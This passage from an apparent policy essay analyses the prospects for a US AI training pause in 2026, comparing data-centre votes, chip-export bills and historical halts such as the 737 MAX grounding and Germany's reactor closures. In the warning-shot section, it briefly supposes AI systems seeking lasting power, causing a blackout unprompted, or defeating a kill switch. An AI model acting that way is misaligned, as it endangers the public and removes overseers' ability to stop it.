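| White House accord | 29 September 2026 | Probably, through the warnings that followed them |

Crowell & Moring is the source for the FRONTIER Act's date. Amodei's support for government intervention also predates July. In June, he complained in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that political institutions were far slower than AI, and he wanted officials to have authority to intervene when a company planned to deploy a dangerous system. The incidents therefore strengthened a campaign he had already begun.

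It is harder to tell whether California's audit laws of 2026 originated as a response to the July incidents. Legislators there normally have to introduce bills by February, so the audit proposals probably existed before the incidents, but members can rewrite a bill late in the session. In either case, an audit law requires a developer to let somebody inspect its work but does not require it to stop that work.

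### The data-centre votes of November 2026

On 3 November, voters could limit data centres directly through local ballot measures. Bonatesta (2026), in *Voters favored limiting data center development*, counted 41 such measures and found that voters favoured limits in 40, approving 27 that restricted or opposed data centres and defeating 13 that would have helped or endorsed them. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected an extra review for certain developments. Other counts differ slightly, and FOX 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026) cites one with 44 successful restrictions.

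Most of the 27 data center measures that voters approved were narrower than the bans or halts to all planned facilities described in Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026). Five were complete bans and twelve were partial ones. Three towns in Maine adopted six-month moratoriums, the same length as the pause requested in 2023. In Grove City, Ohio, residents gained a vote on any development that covers more than 50 acres, draws more than 20 megawatts of power or needs more than 500,000 gallons of water a day. Two Illinois measures were only advisory.

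Voters mainly cared about electricity bills, water, land and local control. Jamil Davis, who organises Black voters in northern Florida, told Mother Jones that people on the doorstep kept raising utility bills and data centres. Betz (2026) also emphasises energy costs and local control in *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*. Some opponents had long complained that developers put polluting facilities in Black and Latino neighbourhoods. In *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, Landes warns against reading these votes as support for a halt to AI research, which seems right given what voters cared about.

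The limits might slow AI development anyway if enough places adopted them, but the most common design is not well suited to that. The National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* says that many measures, particularly in the Midwest, apply only above a set power level, typically 25 megawatts. If each H100 chip needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling and other equipment, a site just under that level could run nearly 18,000 of them. At the speed assumed in the earlier calculations, they would complete a training run of 10^25 operations, the threshold in the Sanders bill, in about 16 days. The restrictions could also help companies that already own data centres by making it harder for new competitors to build.

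These measures passed because the three streams met easily at the local level. Residents could see the problem on their bills or near their homes, town officials already had zoning powers, and in many places citizens could put a question on the ballot themselves. According to Mother Jones, citizens initiated more than half of the measures. The campaign group Data Center Resistance says that technology companies and their allies outspent local campaigners by about 100 to 1, although that figure comes from one side of the dispute.

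Congress defined the problem the same way. Six days after the election, the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill on energy permits. Crowell & Moring explain that the bill includes protections for electricity customers who share the grid with data centres. Senators had introduced it in September, so they had a text ready when the voters' complaint became obvious.

### The Nvidia scandal and the chip bills

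The closest comparison for an AI pause is the Nvidia scandal, because within weeks it made a stalled proposal likely to become law. On 29 October, *The New York Times* reported that US intelligence officials had concluded that a former executive of Megaspeed was a Chinese intelligence asset with a close relationship to Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive. Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company and major Nvidia customer, already faced allegations that it had helped supply restricted chips to China.

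In Lau and colleagues' account, Huang acknowledged an affair on 8 November and resigned on 12 November. The board reinstated him 11 days later, after Trump had lobbied its members. Between his resignation and reinstatement, the Commerce Department issued a rule aimed at a loophole that let Chinese developers rent restricted chips in overseas data centres, and a House committee chairman released the records of chip sales that the department had approved for China.

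Huang denied the most serious suspicions in written testimony, saying that he had never believed the woman was a spy and that Nvidia had never knowingly sold restricted chips to a customer it expected to divert them. But The Business Times' *Nvidia’s scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls* reports that on 1 December he conceded under oath that some chips had ended up in China.

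Members of Congress already had bills to control exports of chips and chipmaking equipment. The AI Overwatch Act restricts sales of advanced chips to China, the Chip Security Act requires exported chips to have a means of tracking, and the MATCH Act restricts sales of chipmaking equipment. In 2025, Nvidia and the White House had persuaded Congress to drop a related measure, the GAIN AI Act, from the annual defence bill. A year later, supporters of the bills had another defence bill to use. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) shows that the House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version by mid-October, two weeks before the scandal began.

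On 3 December, 35 days after the first report, Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Banking Committee, accepted the three bills for the final defence package. He was the last lawmaker whose approval was needed. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, attributes this account to people familiar with the negotiations. The package still had to pass both chambers and go to the president, but Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century.

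In November, legislators circulated a version of the AI Overwatch Act that would permanently ban sales of the most advanced chips to China, but Eastland describes a later version with a ban of at least 18 months. Negotiators also softened the MATCH Act to let foreign companies service restricted machines with American permission.

| Condition | Chip restrictions | AI pause |
|---|---|---|
| Text available before attention rose | Yes, and supporters had tried a related measure in 2025 | Only in part. Sanders and Casar introduced their bill in September |
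| Support from party leaders | Johnson and Jeffries both wanted restrictions in the defence bill | Johnson rejected a moratorium, and Jeffries had not endorsed one |
| A bill that Congress had to pass | The defence bill | None |
| Main corporate opponent | Nvidia, with its chief executive in disgrace | Several developers, none of them so badly weakened |
| Trump's position | Close to Huang, but against sales of the newest chips to China | Against slowing American AI development |
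| Effect on rivalry with China | Slows China | Slows the United States, unless China also stops |

The scandal shows that Congress can act on AI quickly and against the wishes of the industry's most valuable company. Timing also helped, because Republican leaders had a reason to settle the terms before Democrats took control in January. But the case is an imperfect guide to how Congress would treat a pause. Legislators were reacting to a story about spying and favouritism, and many had wanted tougher controls for years. Fewer would already want to act if the scandal were about an unsafe model. A pause would also hurt American developers at home, whereas chip restrictions mostly limit sales abroad.

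An industry group that included Nvidia used to describe chip tracking as untested and possibly infeasible. In the week of Huang's Senate hearing, Nvidia said it would require some overseas customers to use software that can track the location of its processors. Judgements about technical feasibility can evidently change quickly when a company needs to please Congress. This may matter to supporters of an international pause, which would require governments to know where advanced chips are. The Chip Security Act could therefore make a pause easier to verify, although nobody proposed it for that purpose.

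### Who brought problems and proposals together

Legislators did most of the coupling in the chip case. Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, had sponsored the measure that Nvidia defeated in 2025, and he came back with a new one. He also confronted Huang about the earlier lobbying at a hearing that Eastland says was nationally televised. Banks showed the persistence that Kingdon expected of policy entrepreneurs, and he also had a vote in the chamber. Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, backed all three bills, so supporters could present them as bipartisan.

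The most active policy entrepreneurs for an AI pause were Sanders, Casar and campaign groups such as the Future of Life Institute. They had a written proposal and a public audience, but no support from a committee chair and no must-pass bill to attach the proposal to. After the election, others with better access to the incoming majority promoted milder measures. Lau and colleagues report that the Leadership Now Project, a business leaders' group, asked for mandatory incident reports and government power to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models. Lori Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act to add audits of AI that helps build new AI, and was prepared to go ahead without her Republican co-sponsor.

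Companies also had far more lobbyists in Washington. Public Citizen's *Generative Influence* found that the number of lobbyists working on AI had grown by nearly 170 per cent in three years, and the number working on data centres by nearly 500 per cent. Not all of these lobbyists worked for AI companies, since non-profits hire lobbyists too.

### Whether large technology firms control all three streams

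Khanal, Zhang and Taeihagh (2024), in *Why and How is the Power of Big Tech Increasing*, explain how large technology companies became active in all three streams. The companies affect which problems people notice by hiring leading researchers and running the platforms where people get their news. Because they own the digital infrastructure, their products often look like the cheapest and most practical solution. Khanal and colleagues also point to the growing number of people who move between jobs in government and at these companies.

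Khanal, Zhang and Taeihagh (2026) add in their follow-up, *The rise of Big Tech as super policy entrepreneurs*, that institutions and politics still limit Big Tech's influence. Taeihagh told NUS, his university in Singapore, that public backlash can stop the companies from getting their way. He also thinks the race between the United States and China makes both governments less willing to regulate their own firms.

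Events in 2026 provide a rough test, because several of the industry's most powerful people asked for a slower pace. If companies controlled all three streams, policy should have moved in the direction they wanted, but it did so only in part. The companies got an accord built around the outside scrutiny that Anthropic and OpenAI had already offered. They did not get the government-backed limits on progress that Amodei had asked for, which Trump publicly rejected within three days. Nvidia was losing its fight over chip exports, and the industry lost nearly every local vote on data centres.

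Defenders of the theory could reply that pacing served the companies' interests too. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argues that expensive rules protect established firms from new ones. It reports that Anthropic is paying the consultancy Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator, a sum few start-ups could afford. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that the race is dangerous but objects to letting the company that is winning it set everyone's pace.

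Both criticisms are reasonable, but they make the theory harder to test. If a company acts from self-interest both when it opposes regulation and when it requests it, no lobbying position could count against the theory. A more informative test would be whether a company supports rules that would clearly set it back. The evidence on this is mixed. Amodei accepted outside evaluators and some delay, which took money and time, but he opposed a pause, which would set Anthropic back far more.

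The test is also imperfect because the theory Khanal and his co-authors propose is mainly about firms with large digital platforms, such as Google and Microsoft, and OpenAI and Anthropic don't quite fit that description. Technology companies also want different things. Amodei asked for stricter chip controls while Nvidia lobbied against them. Musk endorsed Amodei's essay in the same year that, according to Mother Jones, he spent $474 million on Republicans, conservative groups and pro-AI candidates.

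The theory better explains which options reached officials. Companies supplied the evaluators, the language of "pacing" and most of the technical advice, and in September officials adopted something close to what the companies had offered. No large developer used that position to promote a government-imposed pause, so the pause's supporters had to find experts, money and votes elsewhere.

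## How accidents led to halts in other fields

Governments have halted dangerous activities before, sometimes within days of an accident. The 2023 open letter used this as an argument, listing gain-of-function research, which can make viruses deadlier or better at spreading, among the technologies that society had already paused. That research is one of the five cases below. Four ended in a halt, and in the fifth a very popular gun control measure failed in the US Senate. The time to a decision runs from the trigger to the first decision to halt or, in the gun case, to the Senate vote.

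| Case | Trigger | Time to decision | Legal instrument | Who could block it | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boeing 737 MAX, United States | Crashes on 29 October 2018 (189 deaths) and 10 March 2019 (157 deaths) | 135 days from the first crash, 3 from the second | Emergency order by the aviation regulator | A federal appeals court | After 20 months, when the regulator approved a redesign |
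| German nuclear reactors | Fukushima accident in Japan, 11 March 2011 | 4 days to the announcement, 7 to the order closing the Biblis plant | State orders under existing nuclear law, then a new statute | State governments and courts, then parliament | Eight reactors never reopened, and the last three in Germany closed in April 2023 |
| US gain-of-function research | Safety lapses at government laboratories, announced from 19 June 2014 | 120 days | White House decision to withhold research money | Hardly anyone outside the executive branch | On 19 December 2017, when case-by-case review replaced the pause |
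| Recombinant DNA research | A published warning by scientists, 21 September 1973 | 308 days | None, only a request in scientific journals | Any laboratory that chose to ignore it | Scientists agreed on safety rules in February 1975, and official guidelines followed in June 1976 |
| US background checks for gun buyers | Sandy Hook school shooting, 14 December 2012 (26 deaths at the school) | 124 days | Amendment to a Senate bill | 41 senators, the House or the president | Failed by 54 votes to 46, with 60 needed |

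### The two Boeing crashes

Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea after a faulty sensor caused flight-control software called MCAS to push the plane's nose down repeatedly. On 7 November, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, issued an emergency directive reminding pilots how to respond, and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a repair. According to FlightGlobal, the agency concluded in a risk analysis finished on 3 December that the flaw, if uncorrected, could cause as many as 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet.

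The FAA still did not ground the plane. Aerospace America reported that the agency's administrator later told Congress it had believed the directive was enough. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which the committee's Democratic staff wrote, calls this decision a gamble. In February 2019, the FAA's head of safety described the first crash to the committee's leaders as a "one-off". Boeing delivered nearly 150 more of the planes before the second crash.

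Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed less than a month later. The next day, the FAA told foreign regulators that it had no data to justify action. By 12 March, China, Britain, France, Germany and several other countries had grounded the plane, but that evening the FAA's acting head still saw "no basis" for doing so. On the morning of 13 March, Boeing showed officials data in which the two flights looked alike. It also told them that the position of a part found in the wreckage meant MCAS could have been active. The FAA grounded the fleet at 3 p.m. Boeing said it had recommended the grounding, according to Business Jet Traveler.

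The FAA attributed its change of mind to new evidence. Axios' *FAA grounds Boeing 737 MAX aircraft* (2019) described the decision as a retreat from the agency's earlier assurances. The new evidence was real, but the FAA had known about the defect since November and had a forecast of further crashes since December. A second crash made it much harder to blame the pilots of the first, and the foreign groundings probably mattered too. The crash, the groundings and the new evidence all came within three days, so nobody can say how much each contributed. People who warn about advanced AI are mostly in the position the FAA's analysts were in that December, with a forecast and some evidence of a defect.

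The terms of the grounding are a useful model for a pause. The FAA's *Operators of Boeing Company Model 737-8 and Boeing Company Model 737-9 Airplanes* (2019) relied on a law that lets the agency act immediately in a safety emergency. It stopped ordinary flights but left room for test flights of a repaired design, whereas the Sanders bill has no clear exemption for safety fixes. The grounding's end was also easier to define. Under the FAA's *Operators of Boeing Company Model 737-8 and Boeing Company Model 737-9 Airplanes* (2020), US airlines had to make specified repairs and train their pilots before flying the planes again. An inspector can check both conditions much more easily than whether a new department is "fully staffed".

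The FAA has also grounded aircraft when nobody had died. In 2013, it grounded the Boeing 787 after battery fires. In January 2024, it grounded 171 Boeing 737 MAX 9s the day after a panel blew off one in flight. Congress had blamed the FAA for waiting in an earlier case, which may have made it act sooner in 2024, although the 2013 grounding came before that criticism.

### German reactors after Fukushima

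On 15 March 2011, four days after the Fukushima accident began, Chancellor Angela Merkel's government announced that Germany's seven oldest reactors would shut down for three months. An eighth, already out of service, had to stay off. Winter (2013), in *The Rise and Fall of Nuclear Energy Use in Germany*, gives two reasons for the speed. Merkel argued that if a country as technically advanced as Japan could not prevent such an accident, Germany had to reconsider nuclear power. Several states were also about to hold elections, and the governing parties feared heavy losses because most voters opposed nuclear energy.

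The policy was nearly a decade old. Activists had campaigned against nuclear power since the early 1970s, and in 2002 a coalition of Social Democrats and Greens had passed a law to phase it out. Merkel's coalition had extended the reactors' lives only a few months before Fukushima, so the government could largely go back to the earlier law. This is the long "softening" that Kingdon described. Supporters of an AI pause have had less than four years since the 2023 letter, and no government has adopted a version of their policy that a later government could restore.

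Germany could also replace the electricity from its nuclear plants, which supplied 22.4 per cent of the country's total in 2010. Winter argues that politicians were free to follow public opinion because supplies looked secure without nuclear power and the big energy companies had a realistic alternative in renewables. The government offered financial support for the change as part of the deal. The replacement was affordable, though electricity prices later rose by more than officials had expected.

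The legal basis for the three-month shutdown was weak. The state governments that supervised the reactors had to issue the orders, and Hesse ordered the two Biblis reactors to close on 18 March. Their owner, RWE, sued. In February 2013, a state court ruled that the state ministry had not properly heard the company and had exceeded its discretion, according to Power Magazine. The Federal Administrative Court dismissed Hesse's appeal that December. World Nuclear News' *German nuclear shutdown unlawful* notes that this made the ruling final.

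RWE's victory could not reopen the plant. Parliament had passed a new phase-out law in summer 2011, and Biblis lost its right to operate when that law took effect on 6 August, according to the Hessische Landesregierung's *Rückbau des Atomkraftwerkes Biblis*. The ruling did help RWE claim damages. DW's *EnBW loses nuclear damages case* reports that EnBW, another energy company, sought €261 million over the closure of its reactors but lost because it had not challenged the shutdown promptly.

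The statute was legally sounder but expensive. In December 2016, the Federal Constitutional Court found that it did not violate the companies' property rights, but that they deserved reasonable compensation for some of their losses (*Constitutional Court ruling on the acceleration of nuclear phase-out in Germany*, 2016). In 2021, the government agreed to pay four companies about €2.4 billion.

A legally weak halt therefore lasted long enough for parliament to replace it with a legally stronger one. Parliament could do this because the coalition that ordered the shutdown also held a majority there. A US president who ordered a 90-day AI pause would have to find 60 votes in the Senate before the pause expired or a court blocked it.

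### Two halts in biology

In 1973 biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and copy it inside bacteria, a technique called recombinant DNA. Some of them worried that the altered bacteria might escape and spread disease. After a conference that summer, two scientists published a letter asking the US National Academy of Sciences to look into the danger. On 26 July 1974, Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a second letter, in the journal *Science*, asking laboratories everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new toxins or resistance to antibiotics, and the other would add DNA from animal viruses.

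Researchers generally complied, although nobody had been hurt and no law required them to stop. In February 1975, scientists met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume most of the work under safety precautions that matched the risk. The precautions included sealed laboratories for the more dangerous experiments and weakened bacteria that would struggle to survive outside the lab. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded much of the research, turned this approach into guidelines on 23 June 1976. The guidelines did not bind private companies. Congress considered several bills to extend them to companies but passed none.

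Many leaders of AI companies also say their work is dangerous, but the biologists had much less to lose by stopping. They worked in fairly few laboratories, many had the same funder, and the biotechnology industry barely existed. The halt covered a few experiments that scientists could describe precisely, and they soon had a workable way to resume them. Berg had already put off one of his own experiments without waiting for competitors to do the same, whereas Amodei wanted common limits before companies slowed down for long.

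The gain-of-function pause had more to do with accidents, although none of them involved gain-of-function experiments or made anyone ill. On 19 June 2014, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) announced that about 75 of its staff might have come into contact with live anthrax. In July, officials disclosed that government scientists had found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storage room, and that a CDC laboratory had accidentally sent out a sample contaminated with dangerous bird flu.

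Critics of gain-of-function research were ready to use these events. They had been arguing against it since 2011, when two teams reported making bird flu spread between ferrets, and some flu researchers had voluntarily stopped such work for a year in 2012. In July 2014, a group of scientists called for a halt to experiments that might create pandemic viruses until somebody had assessed the risks. They argued that if the best government laboratories could mishandle anthrax, no laboratory should be making more dangerous viruses. This argument effectively coupled the accidents with the policy they wanted. Supporters of an AI pause could make a similar argument from the Hugging Face breach, though it happened during testing, not during the training they want to stop.

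On 17 October 2014, the White House stopped new funding for gain-of-function experiments on influenza and on the viruses that cause SARS and MERS. It did not need a new law because the government was paying for the research, but it could only ask privately funded scientists to join the pause. The NIH's director later said that the pause had stopped 21 projects and that the agency had allowed 10 of them to resume early.

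The pause lasted 38 months because officials wanted a system for reviewing risky projects before they lifted it. That is within the two to four years estimated earlier for a pause under the Sanders bill, even though this field was far smaller and an existing agency was in charge. In May 2025, President Trump ordered another suspension of dangerous gain-of-function research while officials wrote a stricter policy. His opposition to an AI pause therefore does not come from a general objection to halting research.

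### Background checks after Sandy Hook

On 14 December 2012, a gunman killed 20 children and six adults at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Connecticut. Senators Joe Manchin, a Democrat, and Pat Toomey, a Republican, proposed extending background checks to sales at gun shows and on the internet. The president supported the proposal, Democrats controlled the Senate, and about nine in ten Americans told pollsters they favoured checks on all gun buyers.

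On 17 April 2013, the measure got 54 votes. The Democratic leader, Harry Reid, supported it but had switched his vote to no for procedural reasons, so it had 55 supporters, five short of the 60 it needed. Four other Democrats voted against it, all from states where many people own guns. Even with 60 votes, it would still have had to pass the House, where Republicans had a majority and had made no promises.

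People cared less about background checks than the polls suggested. Days after the vote, the Pew Research Center and *The Washington Post* found that 47 per cent were angry or disappointed about the result, while 39 per cent were relieved or happy. Opponents were also better organised, and senators had reason to expect that gun owners would remember the vote longer than supporters of background checks. Support for an AI pause is lower and less stable than support for background checks was.

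The comparison is too gloomy in one respect, because views on AI have not hardened along party lines as much as views on guns had over decades. Several states also acted quickly after Sandy Hook. New York passed stricter gun laws within five weeks, and Colorado and Connecticut had expanded background checks by early April.

### Comparing the conditions

The next table compares the cases on four conditions that might explain why their outcomes differed. A veto point is a stage at which a person or body can stop a decision. The last row describes an AI pause in late 2026.

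| Case | Visible deaths | Ready instrument | Affordable substitutes | Veto points before the decision took effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boeing 737 MAX | 346 in two crashes | Yes | Yes. US airlines had only 74 of the planes | None outside the agency |
| German reactors | None in Germany | Yes, though courts later rejected its use | Mostly | Few. State governments had to cooperate |
| Gain-of-function research | None | Yes | Yes. Most virus research continued | None outside the executive branch |
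| Recombinant DNA | None | No legal one | Yes. Scientists could do other experiments | None, but compliance was voluntary |
| Background checks | 26 at the school | A written amendment, but no existing power | Yes. Most buyers would only have to pass a check | Senate, House and president |
| AI pause | None from the 2026 incidents | Weak for training | Existing models for users, but little for developers | Senate, House and president, if it needs a statute |

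Deaths do not reliably predict whether action follows. The shooting of 20 children did not lead to a federal law, while three of the four halts happened without any prior deaths in the country or field concerned. Deaths may still have mattered for the Boeing 737 MAX, since the FAA waited for a second fatal crash before grounding the plane. They seem to matter most when officials already have the power to act but do not want to.

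Each halt left people with other aircraft to fly, other fuels to burn or other subjects to study. But a measure could require little sacrifice and still fail, as background checks did.

The clearest difference is that the FAA, the German government and the White House could stop an activity first and deal with objections later, while supporters of background checks had to win every vote before anything changed. Supporters of an American AI pause would be in much the same position as the background-check supporters, unless a president were willing to rely on the weak existing powers over training. Five cases cannot show that this difference caused the outcomes, because the gun measure also faced an unusually strong lobby. But the June 2026 shutdown of Anthropic's newest models is consistent with that explanation, since the Commerce Department also acted first and left others to argue about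 the law.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

Aircraft and reactors need a licence to operate. A regulator that halts one withdraws its permission, and the company has to show again that the product is safe. American AI developers need no licence to train a model, so a government that wanted to stop them would have to justify the halt, often before the model existed.

The Boeing grounding also stopped the use of a product, not its development. Boeing kept building the plane for most of 2019 and stored the new planes. The closest AI equivalent is the June order against Anthropic's released models. A pause would stop work on systems that have not yet harmed anyone, so supporters would have to rely much more on forecasts.

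Engineers could also identify what was wrong with the 737 MAX: its software relied on one sensor, which Boeing could change. Researchers have no agreed repair of this kind for advanced AI. The German case is closer to AI because the government closed the reactors when it no longer accepted the risk, not because it had found a particular fault. That halt became permanent, which may worry people who support only a temporary pause.

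Rivalry with other countries was weaker in these cases, though not absent. The FAA grounded the 737 MAX even though this hurt America's largest aircraft maker and helped its European competitor, Airbus. But nobody thought that grounding an airliner would shift the military balance with China. Less money was also at stake. The gain-of-function pause stopped 21 projects, whereas four American technology companies planned to invest hundreds of billions of dollars in 2026, much of it in AI.

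Other differences would make an AI pause easier. A reactor that shuts down stops supplying electricity at once, but a developer that pauses training can keep selling its existing models. Only a few companies train the most advanced systems, so a government would have to deal with far fewer organisations than the biologists did in 1974.

### How famous cases mislead

Four of these five cases ended in a halt because people studying halts choose cases like these, so the proportion doesn't show how often accidents lead to one. If the Ethiopian Airlines plane had landed safely and Boeing had finished its repair on time, few people would now remember the Lion Air crash as a failure to ground an aircraft. It would be one of many accidents after which a regulator issued instructions to pilots and the planes kept flying.

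Fukushima is a better test than most of whether accidents cause halts, because many countries learned of the same accident on the same day. Germany closed reactors. China suspended approvals for new nuclear plants within a week but kept its existing ones running. France and the United States also kept theirs running, and American regulators ordered safety improvements a year later. Looking only at Germany would greatly exaggerate the accident's own effect. German politics, including a strong Green party and upcoming state elections, probably explains more of the difference.

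Some far deadlier accidents led to no general halt. A gas leak from a pesticide factory in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in December 1984. The US Congress responded two years later with a law that made companies disclose which hazardous chemicals they kept. The AI equivalent would be a law on incident reports, which is close to what several members of Congress were proposing in late 2026.

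Famous failures can mislead in the other direction, because legislation may still pass years later. In June 2022, a month after another school shooting, in Uvalde, Texas, Congress passed a modest gun law with stricter checks on buyers under 21. It came more than nine years after a broader measure failed in April 2013.

A fairer study would start with the accidents instead of the halts. It would list every event in a field that met Birkland's definition and, before looking at what happened next, record whether an agency already had the power to stop the activity. In aviation, the list would contain hundreds of fatal crashes and only a handful of cases where the FAA grounded a whole type of aircraft.

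## Events that might open a window for a pause

No proposal for an AI pause had passed through an agenda window in Washington by early December 2026. A later window could open in the problem stream, with an event that makes AI look more dangerous, or in the politics stream, with a change in who holds power or in the legislation they have to pass. The durations in the table are rough guesses based on earlier cases. The last column gives the proposal officials would most likely choose, which is usually not a pause.

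| Event | Stream | How long the window might last | Ready proposal it would most likely carry |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI failure that kills people or interrupts services | Problem | Weeks to a few months | Emergency shutdown powers, as in the AI Kill Switch Act or the FRONTIER Act |
| Attack in which a state or criminals use AI | Problem | Weeks, or longer if attacks continue | Chip restrictions, limits on access to models, money for defence |
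| Sharp rise in unemployment that people blame on AI | Problem | A year or more | Income support and retraining |
| Disclosure from inside a company | Problem | One or two weeks, unless hearings follow | Audits, incident reports, whistleblower protection |
| New Congress on 3 January 2027 | Politics | About a year, until the presidential campaign takes over | Testing and reporting rules |
| Must-pass bill | Politics | The last few weeks of negotiation | Chip restrictions, money for government testing |
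| 2028 elections | Politics | Roughly the new president's first year | Whatever the winners campaigned on |
| Understanding between the United States and China | Politics | Months, if relations stay good | An incident hotline, or at most something like MIRI's draft agreement |

### How quickly the September opening closed

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic gives some idea of how long a disclosure holds attention. The Straits Times' *US lawmakers call for new AI rules after Anthropic researchers’ safety warnings* reported a broader reaction than to earlier warnings from company staff, including from lawmakers who seldom take a forceful position on AI. On 15 September, ten House members from both parties wrote to Speaker Johnson and Hakeem Jeffries, calling the summer's incidents "warning shots" and asking for immediate legislation. But less than two weeks after Coxon spoke out, the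 House left for its election recess. It left a day early because Johnson cancelled Thursday's votes, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails*.

The letter also shows which proposals were most readily available. ExecutiveGov's *Bipartisan Lawmakers Press House Leaders on AI Risks* lists several bills, including one that would make developers publish information about their training data, one on how federal agencies manage AI risks and one on AI's environmental effects. Another, the CREATE AI Act, would give more researchers access to computing power. None of these bills would have stopped a training run. The next day, a coalition of campaign groups asked Senate leaders for binding standards and independent audits, which it described as a minimum. The coalition included the Future of Life Institute, the organisation behind the 2023 pause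 letter, which thus joined a request for something milder than a pause while senators were paying attention.

### Shocks to the problem stream

A failure that interrupts everyday services would put the most direct pressure on officials. Wiblin's mildest example is another incident like the Hugging Face breach, but one in which the AI seeks lasting power or disrupts services that ordinary people use. The most severe examples are disabled infrastructure, a rogue system that nobody can fully shut down, and a pandemic caused by AI.

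Job losses would stay in the news longest, because the government publishes new figures every month. Congress would probably respond with spending first. When the pandemic put millions of Americans out of work in March 2020, it passed a relief package of about $2 trillion that month, including larger unemployment benefits. Some people who want to stop AI think anger about jobs could produce the votes to do it. That seems possible if losses are severe, but legislators would have trouble presenting a pause as a remedy, because employers could keep using existing systems during it.

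Public attention to a disclosure can last for days or years. In October 2021, the former Facebook employee Frances Haugen told senators that the company knew its products could harm children. Nearly three years later the Senate passed a children's online safety bill by 91 votes to 3, but that Congress ended before the House voted on it. An AI researcher with internal documents might do more for a pause than Coxon did, because documents give a committee something to investigate after the first headlines.

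### A power-grid failure and the tests for a warning shot

Supporters of a halt have published eight tests for whether a warning shot would lead to effective action. They applied most of the tests to AI-caused pandemics, several military uses of AI, and cyberattacks on infrastructure, and concluded that quite possibly no event would produce an adequate response.

Suppose that in February 2027 a blackout leaves 12 million people across Ohio, Pennsylvania and parts of neighbouring states without electricity for three days. Dozens die, mostly from cold. Investigators then find that AI agents had been active in the control systems of two power companies.

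| Test | What it asks | The blackout |
|---|---|---|
| Likely | Could this plausibly happen? | Uncertain. Hackers cut power to about 230,000 Ukrainians in 2015, but only for a few hours |
| Timely | Would it come early enough for a halt to help? | Yes, unless somebody has already built a system that people cannot control |
| Visceral | Would it make a strong impression? | Yes |
| Sudden | Would people experience it as a single moment? | Yes |
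| Unexpected | Would it surprise people enough to change their minds? | Partly. Films and official warnings have prepared people for hacked power grids |
| Attribution | Would people believe that AI caused it? | Doubtful for the first weeks |
| Backlash | Would people turn against further AI development? | Depends on who gets the blame |
| Response available | Is a legitimate proposal ready, with well-placed advocates, and have milder measures failed? | Yes for shutdown powers, only in part for a pause |

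The blackout does well on the tests that concern attention, because visible disruption seems to attract more of it than technical seriousness does. When criminals attacked the American company Colonial Pipeline in 2021, they never reached the pipeline's controls, but the company shut the pipeline down as a precaution and drivers queued for petrol. The attack became national news and the White House got involved. The attacks on Ukraine's grid were more sophisticated but had much less effect on the public outside Ukraine.

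Blame for a blackout is harder to assign. In August 2003 about 50 million people in the United States and Canada lost power, partly because a software fault had silenced the alarms at an Ohio company. Officials in each country first blamed the other country, and investigators took three months to publish their initial findings. The official explanation included the software fault, but Congress's main response, two years after the blackout, was a law that made grid reliability standards compulsory for power companies. Lawmakers could easily focus on power companies again after the imaginary blackout of 2027, especially if those companies had neglected their security.

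### How blame changes the response

If investigators blame a foreign state, most of the anger will go to that state. Congress could impose sanctions, fund better defences and tighten chip exports, and many members would want American AI to improve faster. A pause would look like disarming after an attack. Investigators might also assign blame too late to shape the first response. The United States took seven months to publicly accuse North Korea of the 2017 WannaCry ransomware attack.

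An attack by criminals would probably bring a narrower response. Within three weeks of the Colonial Pipeline attack, the government ordered pipeline companies to report cyberattacks, and federal investigators soon recovered part of the ransom. After an AI-assisted blackout, legislators might require developers to check customers' identities or restrict their models' hacking abilities. If the criminals had used a model that anyone can download, ordering the developer to shut it down wouldn't stop people from running their own copies. That would strengthen the case for banning the release of such models, although companies could still train them for their own use.

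The event most favorable to a pause would be a blackout that an AI system caused without anyone asking it to, though its effect would depend on the details. The developer could blame a badly configured test, as companies did in the summer of 2026. If the system came from a Chinese company, Congress might ban Chinese models and leave American ones alone. If it came from an American company and engineers turned it off within an hour, the AI Kill Switch Act would look like the obvious answer. The blackout would help a pause most if somebody tried the kill switch and it failed, because legislators would then find it harder to settle for the act, which is milder than a pause.

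Some advocates plan for the first 72 hours after an incident because they believe the first plausible explanation tends to stick. The Hugging Face breach partly supports this belief, since people still saw it as a security problem after the later revelations. But a prepared explanation has to be true, because campaigners who wrongly blamed AI on the first day of a blackout would have less influence after the next one.

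### Shocks that speed up development

In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. A senior American admiral called it "a hunk of iron almost anyone could launch". The public already knew about Soviet hydrogen bombs and missile tests, but the satellite made them fear that the United States was falling behind. Within a year, Congress had created NASA and passed a law that put large sums into science education. By 1959 the National Science Foundation's budget had more than tripled from its pre-Sputnik level.

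A demonstration of AI's power could have the same effect if Americans saw it as a sign of a rival's progress. After the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong and apparently cheap model in January 2025, the investor Marc Andreessen called it "AI's Sputnik moment" and Trump described it as a wake-up call for American industry, but neither was asking for restraint. Military successes would be even less likely to lead to a pause, because generals tend to want more AI after seeing it used to win a battle.

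A shock can also lead to both tighter rules and faster research. After letters containing anthrax killed five people in 2001, Congress restricted access to dangerous pathogens. It also increased spending on defence against biological weapons several times over, and many more laboratories began to work with such pathogens. An AI-assisted attack might well lead to a similar mix, with licences for some users and a large programme to build defensive AI. Supporters of a pause could win new rules and still see AI development speed up.

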